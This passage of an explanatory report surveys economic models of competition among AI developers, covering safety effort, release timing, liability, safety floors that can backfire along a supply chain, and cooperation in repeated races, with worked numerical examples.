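The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out if one firm is safer than another. If the rival's system has only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the firm's expected payoff from losing is −30, so winning is only 10 better. A careful rival therefore greatly reduces the incentive to hurry. In an account for their school, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda say that competitors should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and slower development, and that all of them may end up better off. A government project that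 puts safety before speed could have the same effect, even though it adds a competitor. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the contest from the shared hazard and finds that rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan also cautions that their response depends on how the prize is divided.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the extra resources can improve safety when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but they increase the risk of catastrophe when there are more.

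A firm may have two reasons to hurry, to get the prize sooner and to take it from a rival. If all firms have more resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one of them does, so each has less reason to try to change the date. Firms that expect to gain from AGI's arrival then have less reason to hurry and can spend more on safety. Firms that expect to lose from it have a reason to delay it, but that reason weakens if their rivals will get there soon anyway. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

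Polborn's earlier model leads to a different conclusion about the number of developers. A single developer is still safest, but two are the most dangerous, and each further competitor makes the best equilibrium safer or leaves it unchanged, provided no developer values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. In his numerical example, a developer's gain from winning is a tenth of its loss from a catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to recklessness. A developer's chance of winning is proportional to its recklessness raised to a power α, so a higher α makes a small lead in recklessness more decisive.

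| Developers | Risk of catastrophe if α = 3 | Risk of catastrophe if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |

With more competitors, becoming slightly more reckless is less likely to put a developer ahead of them all, but a catastrophe is just as bad for it as before. Polborn also assumes that caution uses up no resources, so adding developers doesn't leave each with less to devote to it. A regulator considering a merger between developers would need to know which model is closer to the truth, because going from five developers to two reduces the risk in the 2026 model but increases it in Polborn's.

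Competition can also increase safety effort when the main danger is to a company's own business. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies firms that build products on one provider's language model and bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, partly because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because the firms do not pay it for the full benefit of its investment. Competing firms' safety efforts are substitutes, because a firm that loses sales to a safer rival has fewer sales on which safety can save money. These results apply to everyday errors, not catastrophes.

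### Test first or release early

In the model of Choi and colleagues, two developers choose when to release their systems. Each can release its system in the first period, or test it first and decide in the second period whether to release it. An unsafe system causes harm as soon as it is released, and its developer then withdraws it.

Suppose a safe system earns its developer 100 per period, or 50 if both developers are on the market. Each system has a 40% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe one costs its developer 175 in liability, or half that if both are on the market. Testing reveals for certain whether a system is safe. A developer that releases alone in the first period therefore earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 175 = −10 on average, and the two developers together do best if both wait.

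However, a developer that releases early and alone gets a head start. If both systems turn out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market in the second period. For instance, early users provide data for improving the system and may find it inconvenient to switch. The table gives each developer's expected profit over both periods.

| Early developer's later market share | Systems | Both wait | Both release early | One releases early (early developer; late developer) | Equilibrium |
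|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Unrelated | 42 | 37 | 35.6; 38.4 | Both wait |
| 70% | Unrelated | 42 | 37 | 39.2; 34.8 | Both wait, or both release |
| 70% | Identical | 30 | 25 | 32; 18 | Both release |

In the last row, each developer earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It happens because the systems are similar. The chance that both are safe is only 36% if the systems are unrelated, but 60% if they are identical. Similarity therefore makes the developers more likely to compete for the same customers, which makes a head start worth more.

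The middle row has two equilibria, one in which both developers wait and a bad one in which both release early. A developer loses 2.8 by releasing early if its rival waits, but gains 2.2 if its rival also releases early. Its expected loss in the first period is 10 if it releases alone and 5 if the two share the market, so a rival's early release makes its own more attractive. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad equilibrium to the fear of missing out. A regulator could rule it out with a divide-and-conquer offer that pays one developer just over 2.2 to wait, since the other would then wait without payment.

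### Waiting for a rival to go first

The opposite problem can occur when tests are unreliable and the systems are alike. Suppose the systems are identical, the risk is 50%, and a test detects an unsafe system only 70% of the time. The liability is still 175, and the early developer's later share is still 70%. If one developer releases early, the other learns for certain whether its own system is safe.

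If both developers release early, each earns 6.25 on average. If both wait, each earns only 2.7. But if one waits while its rival releases, the one that waits earns 15 and the rival loses 2.5. Each developer therefore prefers to wait whatever the other does, so neither releases early, even though both would earn more if both did. At a slightly lower risk of 46%, exactly one of them releases early. The other benefits from what the release reveals, and their joint profit is as high as if both had released, because releasing a second identical system reveals nothing new.

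A developer gains nothing from watching a rival if its own tests are so good that it would trust a clean result even after the rival's system had failed. In the cases that Choi and colleagues analyse in detail, a rival's early release makes such a developer more inclined to release early too. Timing decisions are therefore complements when developers rely on their own tests, but they can be substitutes, with one developer's release encouraging the other to wait, when a rival's experience is more informative.

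Too much waiting reduces the developers' profits but doesn't necessarily hurt society. In the example with a 50% risk, suppose a safe system is worth another 100 per period to users, and an unsafe one causes 1,000 in harm, of which the developers pay only 175. Society then loses 155 on average if both developers wait and 300 if either releases early. Choi and colleagues show more generally that if the harm is large enough, society does better when both wait, unless the second period matters much more than the first.

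### Liability and the head start

For cases in which society would prefer both developers to wait, Choi and colleagues propose a remedy in two steps. The regulator first sets liability so that the developers' joint profit is highest when society is best off. If D is the harm from an unsafe system, B the developer's profit from a safe one and C the benefit to its users, the right liability is

D × B/(B + C).

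With D = 350 and B = C = 100, the developer should pay 175, as in the examples. It pays only half the harm because it gets only half the benefit, and full liability would make it too cautious. If the harm is 1,000, the liability should be 500. As with other charges for actual harm, liability works only if developers judge the risk correctly and can afford to pay.

The second step is to stop competition from driving developers away from their joint interest. If their systems are unrelated, reducing the early developer's later share from 70% to 60% is enough, because waiting is then the only equilibrium. If their systems are identical, releasing early together is still an equilibrium at 60%, so the share has to fall below about 58%.

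Choi and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce the head start by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that developers have more varied approaches to draw on. These two aims may conflict, because developers that all build on the same open model share its flaws. Choi and colleagues also doubt that such measures would be enough, especially when fear of missing out drives early releases. In that case, they see an argument for regulating releases directly according to risk, as the European Union's AI Act does.

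### Complements or substitutes

The sign of g depends on the assumptions about how safety works and what developers compete for.

| Assumption | Safety efforts are |
|---|---|
| Large, independent risks of the same catastrophe | Complements |
| The least careful developer determines the risk | Complements |
| Only the winner's safety matters, and caution slows a developer down | Complements with two teams |
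| A rival's caution makes losing the race less dangerous | Complements |
| Developers share the losses of an early release and trust their own tests | Complements |
| Efforts add up to common protection with diminishing returns | Substitutes |
| A rival's release reveals more than a developer's own tests | Often substitutes |
| Safer products take sales from rivals, as in Tsoy's model | Substitutes |
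| Chances of winning are proportional to speed | Substitutes with three or more equal developers |

Several of these can be true at once. Two developers might respond to a rival's restraint by slowing their work on new models, and also rely on that rival's releases to find out what is safe. A regulator may therefore need a different estimate of g for each choice it wants to influence.

Most of the evidence concerns the assumptions, not how developers actually respond. Competition authorities in Portugal and Britain have reported that user data can help developers improve their models, which supports the idea of a head start. Choi and colleagues also cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that this advantage is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when more data soon stops helping. Evidence that systems are alike doesn't settle the direction of the response, because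 similarity encourages both racing and waiting.

Evidence from inside the companies is mostly anecdotal. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote of constant pressures there "to set aside what matters most". He does not attribute these pressures to competitors in the passage that Choi and colleagues quote. Even if he had, his account would not show whether Anthropic would have done more on safety if its rivals had been more careful.

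Some heads of AI companies have called for regulation while investing billions in the race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Such support is evidence of a spillover, but not of its effect on incentives, because developers that benefit from one another's effort could welcome a common rule even if g = 0 and none of them responded to the others.

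To estimate g, researchers would need cases in which one developer changed its safety effort for its own reasons and its rivals then reacted. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 might be one. But rivals could have responded to the restriction's competitive effect, to what the release revealed about the risks, or to both, and these can have opposite effects on rivals' safety effort.

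## Rules that bind only some developers or only some choices

A regulator may be able to bind only some developers, for instance because the others work abroad or are too small for the rule to cover. It may also bind only some of their choices, such as how much they spend on safety but not how fast they build more capable systems. Developers can still adjust whatever the rule leaves free, and their adjustments can strengthen or weaken the rule's effect.

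### A floor on one developer

In the effort example with a = 1 and no payment, suppose the regulator requires the first developer to make an effort of at least 4 and leaves its two rivals free. The first developer does exactly 4. If s is the effort of each rival, the rivals' best responses give

s = 1 + g(4 + s)/2, so s = (1 + 2g)/(1 − g/2).

Each rival's effort rises from 2 to 2.67 with complements and falls from 0.67 to 0 with substitutes. The table also shows how payoffs change if each unit of a rival's effort is worth e = 1.5, as before.

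| | Substitutes (g = −0.5) | No interaction (g = 0) | Complements (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's effort without a floor | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Each rival's effort with a floor of 4 on one developer | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Total effort without a floor | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total effort with a floor on one developer | 4 | 6 | 9.33 |
| Total effort with a floor on all three | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Change in the bound developer's payoff | −6.2 | −4.5 | +1.3 |
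| Change in each rival's payoff | +3.8 | +4.5 | +5.6 |

For every extra unit of effort that the floor forces on the first developer, each rival changes its effort by g/(2 − g) units. With g = −0.5, the two rivals together cancel 40% of the increase. Total effort still rises, as it does for any g above −2, but the lowest effort in the industry falls to zero. If the danger to the public depends mainly on the least careful developer, this floor increases that danger.

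The bound developer gains in the last column because the floor acts as a commitment. A developer that could commit to its effort first would choose exactly 4 here, since its rivals would respond by doing more. Without the floor it can't make that commitment, because its rivals know that once they had settled on 2.67, it would rather drop back to 2.33.

In the other two columns, the rule leaves the developer it binds worse off and benefits its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem among real companies, where firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind firms that prioritize speed. It adds that countries may face the same trade-off if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

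### What a month of delay is worth

A floor on safety effort does not limit how fast developers build more capable systems. In Gan's model, speed is the choice that matters, and safety effort stays fixed unless a rule changes it.

Each of N developers divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety gets 5%, and developer i chooses the share xᵢ that goes to capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Developer i gets through this period in T(xᵢ) months, and a larger xᵢ shortens that time.

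A catastrophe can happen at any time during the period. The hazard is its monthly rate, and H(x) is the total hazard over the whole period if research has the share x. If all developers choose x, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H(x)). Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is stronger.

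Developer i's payoff is

Uᵢ = e^(−[H(x₁) + … + H(x_N)]/N) × e^(−rT(xᵢ)) × (B + Πpᵢ).

The first factor is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe. The second reduces the payoff by a rate r for every month the developer has to wait. The last contains B, which the developer earns in any case, and a prize Π for commercial leadership, which it wins with probability pᵢ. This probability depends on who arrives when:

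pᵢ = e^(−κT(xᵢ)) / [e^(−κT(x₁)) + … + e^(−κT(x_N))].

Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses a κ of 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, so an early lead helps but does not guarantee a win.

Suppose that all developers are moving at the same speed, and one of them considers arriving a month later. Let V be the amount by which this lowers the hazard from its own systems. Each developer's systems account for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the industry's hazard falls by V/N. The developer loses r by waiting. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N through its lower chance of winning the prize, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least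 r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all developers arrive a month later together. The whole reduction in hazard counts, and nobody loses ground in the contest, so the delay is worthwhile for the developers as a group if

V ≥ r.

Gan calls these thresholds hurdles. With three developers, r = 0.25% per month and π = ½, the hurdle for a racing developer is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, so a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083 for the developer to accept it. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25%, about 1/33 as high.

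In the racing equilibrium, each developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe with 75% probability. The best common rule cuts the research share to 0.06%, which is close to a halt. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If the rule may delay AI by no more than 12 months, the best share is 7.7% and the risk is still 47%. "Best" here means the highest joint payoff for the developers, which leaves out what users would gain from having better AI sooner and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

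The racing hurdle stays high because each developer ignores the part of the hazard that falls on its rivals and wants to take the prize from them. If the prize did not depend on speed, the research share would fall to 0.33% and the risk to 12%. If developers still competed for the prize but counted all the hazard from their own research, the share would fall to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. Either factor alone therefore produces only slow research. A developer that counts a third of the hazard acts as if all its private gains from speed were three times as large, and the prize is the largest of those gains.

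### When one developer slows down

Gan then holds one developer at a lower research share and calculates how the other two respond. All three start at 50%.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three had the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even if one developer almost stops its capability research, the risk falls by only about a quarter as much as it would if the same limit bound everyone. Most of this reduction comes directly from that developer's restraint, which removes nearly a third of the industry's hazard and would lower the risk from 75% to 61% if its rivals did not react. The rivals also slow down, but this lowers the risk by only another four percentage points.

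The rivals have reasons to go either way. When one developer drops back, the others become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and some reason to slow down. But when there are at least three developers, a rival that is less of an outsider also gains more from each further month of head start, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that a slight restraint by one developer makes equal rivals slow down only if

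Π/B > N(N − 2).

With two developers this always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times what each developer earns anyway, and with five, more than 15 times. In the effort example, g changes sign at this threshold. Gan's main case, in which Π = 3B, is exactly at the threshold, so the rivals respond to large restraint by one developer but not to very slight restraint. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up in response to slight restraint.

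An agreement among all three developers to adopt the 0.06% share would remove this problem only if it were binding. At that share, one more month of delay lowers the hazard by 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that an individual developer requires to accept the delay. Each would therefore gain by speeding up again while the others kept to the agreement.

### More safety with speed left free

A rule can also bind every developer but leave one of their choices open. Suppose the regulator requires all three developers to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. In Gan's model, they respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. If a common rule also set the research share, the risk would be 4.1%.

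Developers speed up because extra safety research makes delay less valuable to them. When less hazard is left, a month's delay removes less of it, so V falls below the 8.3% hurdle at the old speed. Speeding up raises V, but in this case developers reach a limit before V returns to the hurdle, because safety research leaves only 75% of their computing power available.

The faster race offsets only part of the benefit of the extra safety. In a separate calculation by Gan, safety research becomes 25% more productive, which would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the developers' speed stayed the same. But the developers increase their research share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the gain is lost. For larger improvements, up to a third is lost. Requiring a safety share of 25% from every developer also reduces the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 18 when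 one developer nearly halts.

The model probably exaggerates how far developers can speed up. The payoff leaves out customers, so a developer loses nothing by taking computing power away from them. At 75% research and 25% safety, it has no capacity left to serve anyone. A real company that did this would lose the revenue that pays for its research, and it would lose customers to rivals that kept serving them.

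Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model the racing hurdle stays at 8.3%, and developers that don't increase their safety spending race exactly as before. The audits can reduce the risk by increasing safety effort or making it more productive, but only within the limits above. Making the accord law would not change this, because each company could still choose its speed.

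This conclusion depends on whether audits can delay releases. Gan's model does not include an auditor who finds a fault or a board that postpones a release because of it. If audits regularly led to such delays, they would limit speed as well as raise safety effort, and an agreement on audits would be closer to a common rule on speed than Gan's calculation implies. Gan also does not model the monitoring or draw any conclusion about how well it works. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether audits delay releases.

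In the model, requiring every developer to publish its capability findings immediately would slow the race, even though the rule does not mention speed. No developer could get ahead of the others, so racing would not help it win the prize. Because all would share the same knowledge, each developer's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and raise the common hazard in the same proportion. Each would then accept a month of delay whenever V is at least r, as under the common rule. Choi and colleagues likewise saw openness as a way to reduce the advantage of an early release. Gan cautions that in practice publication comes with a lag, which restores part of the head start, and that developers keep some research private. Rivals in other countries could also use the findings.

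### How much depends on the inputs

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% risk are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then chooses κ so that the model produces this share. The 8.3% hurdle therefore follows from that assumption. Nobody has measured how much risk reduction a real developer would demand in return for a month's delay.

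Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for a racing developer, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Hurdle under a common rule, per month | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share if speed didn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
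| Research share if developers counted all their own hazard | 3.1% | 3.1% |

A common rule still removes most of the risk, but it lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Competition for the prize also accounts for less of the difference between racing and the common rule. Its share depends on whether the competition is removed first or second, but the average over the two orders falls from 65% to 44%. When research is less dangerous, developers need little extra reason to put half of their computing power into it, so the value of κ that fits is small, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds by only about 1.1.

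If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model no longer fits the assumed race, because developers would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe. Gan reasonably argues that the risk conditional on a rapid takeoff should be higher than a general estimate, but this argument doesn't establish how much higher.

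The number of developers also matters. With two, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 5.0%, the research share falls to 11%, and the risk is 53%. With four, the hurdle is 10.6%, developers put everything that safety doesn't use into research, and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't raise the industry's hazard if everyone's speed stays the same. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

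The two hurdles differ under any calibration, since Nr + κ(N − 1)π is larger than r whenever there is more than one developer. This gap speeds up the race only if V rises with speed, so that delay is most valuable when research is fastest. Slowing down reduces the risk only if safety researchers learn something useful in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

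### A rule on one company in a chain

The developer of a general-purpose AI model and a company that adapts it for a special use, such as writing clinical notes in hospitals, can both make the resulting system safer. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) examine what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

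The regulator moves first. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue, and then the general-purpose developer brings its model to a safety level d. The specialist sees d and brings the final product to a level f, which cannot be lower than d. In the simplest version of the game, safety is the only thing that customers pay for. With the numbers that Laufer and his co-authors use in their examples, revenue equals f. If the companies share it equally, their payoffs are

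developer: ½f − d²
specialist: ½f − (f − d)².

Each company's cost grows with the square of its contribution, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. The specialist moves last and does best by adding ¼ to whatever level it receives. The developer knows this, so it expects its own level d to become d + ¼, and it chooses d = ¼. The product ends up at a level of ½, and each company earns 3/16, or about 0.19.

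Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the final product's safety to at least 0.4. This floor lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because it makes it profitable for the developer to stop contributing. If the developer does nothing for safety, the specialist must reach 0.4 on its own or leave the market. It will comply, because complying earns it 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 and leaving earns it nothing. The developer then receives half of the revenue, 0.2, at no cost, which is slightly more than it earned before.

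In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall to the floor. A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer because it is higher than the level the companies would choose on their own. The most damaging floor is just above 0.375, where a small tightening of the rule reduces safety by a quarter.

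Laufer and colleagues call this effect backfiring. They prove that in every safety-only game with these cost curves, if a fixed split gives both companies some of the revenue, some floor slightly below the unregulated level makes the product less safe. Backfiring can also occur when the companies choose the split after learning the rule. If they choose the split with the highest joint payoff, a floor of 0.49 reduces the final safety level from 0.5 to 0.49.

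This happens because the floor changes what the developer's effort achieves. Without a floor, each unit of safety the developer adds makes the final product one unit safer, because the specialist adds ¼ in any case. If the specialist is only doing what the floor requires, each unit from the developer replaces one from the specialist. It no longer increases revenue and only saves the specialist money, a saving the developer does not share.

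### Floors on both companies

The next table compares rules for different companies in the same example.

| Floor on the developer | Floor on the final product | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
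| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety. The developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist in the market and takes all the profit. A floor on the developer alone also raises safety, but the specialist gains and the developer loses. When both companies have a floor, safety doubles compared with no rule, and both companies earn more.

Both can gain because each would otherwise do too little safety work. A company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in. Their combined earnings would be highest with a developer's level of 0.5 and a final level of 1, which are the floors in the last row.

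The companies could not reach this outcome through a promise alone. Once the developer had brought its model to 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by going on to 1. Stopping at 0.75 would leave the developer with 0.13, less than it earns without any agreement, so a developer that foresees this won't start. The floors replace a commitment that the companies cannot make to each other, much as the floor of 4 does for a single developer when efforts are complements. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

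The regulator can help both companies without finding the best pair of floors. Whatever the fixed split of the revenue, it can set the developer's floor slightly above the level the developer would choose anyway, and set the final product's floor above the level the product would reach anyway by twice that amount. Each company then does a little more, and each earns more. But the regulator must know roughly what the companies would do without a rule. If it sets the final product's floor slightly too low and has no floor for the developer, the rule may fall in the range where it backfires.

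Laufer and colleagues find both effects again in computer simulations that add performance as a second quality customers pay for. In one example, a developer supplies three specialists in different fields. A floor on the specialists alone makes the products less safe in two of the three fields and lowers the total safety of all three. Floors on both the developer and the specialists avoid this and improve the least safe product. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer argues that a regulator should ask what each company in the chain needs to contribute and how a rule for one will change what the others do. He criticizes policy debates for focusing instead on which single company is best placed to prevent harm.

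The companies in this model move in sequence, unlike the developers in the followers' game. The general-purpose developer acts as a leader to the specialist, and it cuts back because it knows the specialist will see this and make up the difference. If both companies had to decide at the same time how much to add, the developer would take the specialist's contribution as given, and each unit of its own would again make the product safer by one unit. It would choose ¼ with or without a floor of 0.4, so the final level would stay at 0.5. In this example, a weak floor on the specialist backfires only because the developer moves first.

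### A model without backfiring

Tsoy also lets the provider of a general-purpose model choose before the competing firms that build on it, but finds that a safety floor on those firms never makes their products less safe. The provider first invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm then decides how much to invest in further safety training, and finally how much to produce.

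Each firm tops up the provider's work to a target level K. If the provider's investment is worth P to a firm, the firm adds

K − P, or nothing if P is already larger than K.

Suppose K is 50 and P is 20, so the firm adds 30. A floor of 40 changes nothing, because the firm reaches 50 anyway. With a floor of 60, the firm tops up to 60, and Tsoy proves that the provider invests at least as much as before. A floor on the provider does not lower the final level either. Firms may cut what they add in response, but never by more than the provider's increase. The danger in this model is that overly strict rules can lead firms to give up using AI or the provider to leave the market.

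Tsoy suggests that Laufer and colleagues find that regulation can backfire because their model has a simple cost curve and leaves out the bargaining process and competition between downstream firms. Changing the assumptions of the safety-only game one at a time can show which of these matters most.

Start with the fee. Suppose the developer and the specialist don't fix a revenue share in advance. Instead they agree on a fee after the developer has finished its safety work, and the fee gives each of them half of what the product earns after the specialist's own safety costs. The developer's payoff becomes

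½[f − (f − d)²] − d².

The specialist now keeps all the revenue from further improvements, because the fee is already settled, so it adds 0.5 instead of 0.25. Without a rule, the developer chooses 0.25 and the final level is 0.75. A floor below 0.75 changes neither choice. A floor of 0.9 raises the developer's level from 0.25 to 0.3, because safer models save the specialist more money when it has to work harder to meet a floor, and the developer can charge for half of that saving. The floor no longer backfires, even though the cost curve is the same and the specialist has no competitors.

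If the revenue share is still fixed in advance, switching to the cost curve in Tsoy's model prevents a floor from backfiring in some cases but not in others. In that model, each unit of safety costs a firm the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so firms aim for a target instead of adding a constant amount. A developer with a fixed revenue share would then contribute nothing as long as the specialist was topping up to its target, so a weak floor could not make the developer do less. But a developer that went beyond the target on its own could still respond to a floor slightly below its level by cutting back and leaving the specialist to meet the floor.

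Competition between the firms does not seem to be what prevents backfiring. It affects the target K, but in the approximation Tsoy uses to solve the model, a firm's investment does not depend on its rivals' investments. That approximation holds if AI gives firms only a moderate cost advantage and accidents are not too expensive. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator can enforce its floors perfectly.

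A regulator planning a rule for downstream companies should find out how they pay for their models. A provider that can raise its price when its model saves customers safety work has a reason to keep investing in safety, but one with a long-term contract for a fixed share of revenue may not. Where fees adjust, it may matter little which company the law holds liable. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability for everyday accidents from downstream companies to the provider, investment in safety stays the same because the provider passes the cost on in its fees.

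## Whether developers respond simultaneously and separately

In the followers' game, each developer chooses once, without seeing its rivals' choices or making agreements with them. Real developers make safety decisions repeatedly and watch one another. Some publish how they will react to their rivals, and in September 2026 the heads of several companies publicly supported slowing down.

### What developers can see of one another

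Developers choose simultaneously if none of them sees the others' choices before making its own, even if they choose at different times. If one developer sets its safety budget in January and another in March, their choices are simultaneous as long as the January figure stays secret until then. If the first developer publishes its figure in February, it becomes a leader to the second. In the testing example, deciding first and publicly led a developer to test for about 15.6 weeks instead of 12.

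Budgets, staffing and the training of unreleased models fit the assumption that developers respond simultaneously fairly well, because rivals learn about them late and only in part. Published safety policies and release dates fit it badly, because a developer can read a rival's policy before writing its own, and can watch a rival's release before deciding whether to release its own finished system. A company that adapts another company's model also moves second, which is why a weak safety floor could backfire in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

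Even secret choices tend to come out eventually. A developer's next release shows roughly how fast it has been working, and rivals can take that into account in their next decisions. A more realistic model is therefore a simultaneous game that the same developers play many times, learning about earlier rounds late and incompletely.

### Playing the same game every year

In the effort example with g = 0, e = 1.5 and no payment, each developer makes an effort of 1 and earns 3.5, although each would earn 8 if all three made an effort of 4. Suppose they play this game every year and see afterwards what the others did. Each could make an effort of 4 until somebody does less, and then return to 1 permanently. A developer that drops to 1 while its rivals stay at 4 earns 12.5 that year. It gains 4.5 once and loses 4.5 in every later year, so it will stay at 4 if next year's payoff is worth at least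 half as much to it as this year's.

The same payoffs can therefore lead to an effort of 1 every year, an effort of 4 every year, or many patterns in between. A regulator that solved the one-year game would forecast an effort of 1, and could be badly wrong even if it had every payoff right.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If the others take two years to notice that one developer has cut back, that developer gains 4.5 twice before they react. With that delay, a developer stays at 4 only if it values next year's payoff at least 71% as much as this year's.

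A rule can also make cooperation between developers harder to sustain. Suppose the regulator requires an effort of at least 2. If cooperation breaks down, the developers now fall back to 2 and still earn 6 each, so they have less to fear from a breakdown. Developers who value next year's payoff at 60% of this year's could sustain an effort of 4 without the rule, but at most 3.6 with it. The rule improves the worst outcome but rules out the best one, so an optimistic regulator would reject it and a pessimistic one might well adopt it.

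### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each choose, at any moment, how fast their capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the g in the effort example). There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Even if the firms then pause, the risk lasts until the threshold catches up.

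Before a disaster, firm i's profit at any moment is

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Racing therefore raises a firm's own profit at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level at the threshold move forward with it at speed g and take no risk. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it.

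For example, suppose α is 20% a year and β is 10%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace, so pacing together lowers each firm's growth by 5 points. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 10 points, because the rival shows no restraint that would offset part of the loss. These two losses are the cutoffs between the three regions.

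| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

In general, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

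In the low-risk region, the firms have no coordination problem. Both earn more by racing, so they would not sign a contract to slow down even if they could. The danger to everyone else may still be unacceptable, since the firms count only their own profits. A regulator would have to change those profits or limit speed directly.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects that the other will race whatever happens. In a numerical example with different parameters, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit if it keeps racing, and 0.340 if it waits for its rival to catch up and the race then resumes. Two level firms that paced forever would get 0.4 each.

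Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would rather spend some time in safety first, even if its rival always races. But the pacing strategy does not lead to safety if capabilities are already far above the threshold. Waiting for safety then takes too long to be worthwhile, so the firms keep racing. A regulator that relies on mutual restraint should therefore act before capabilities reach that point.

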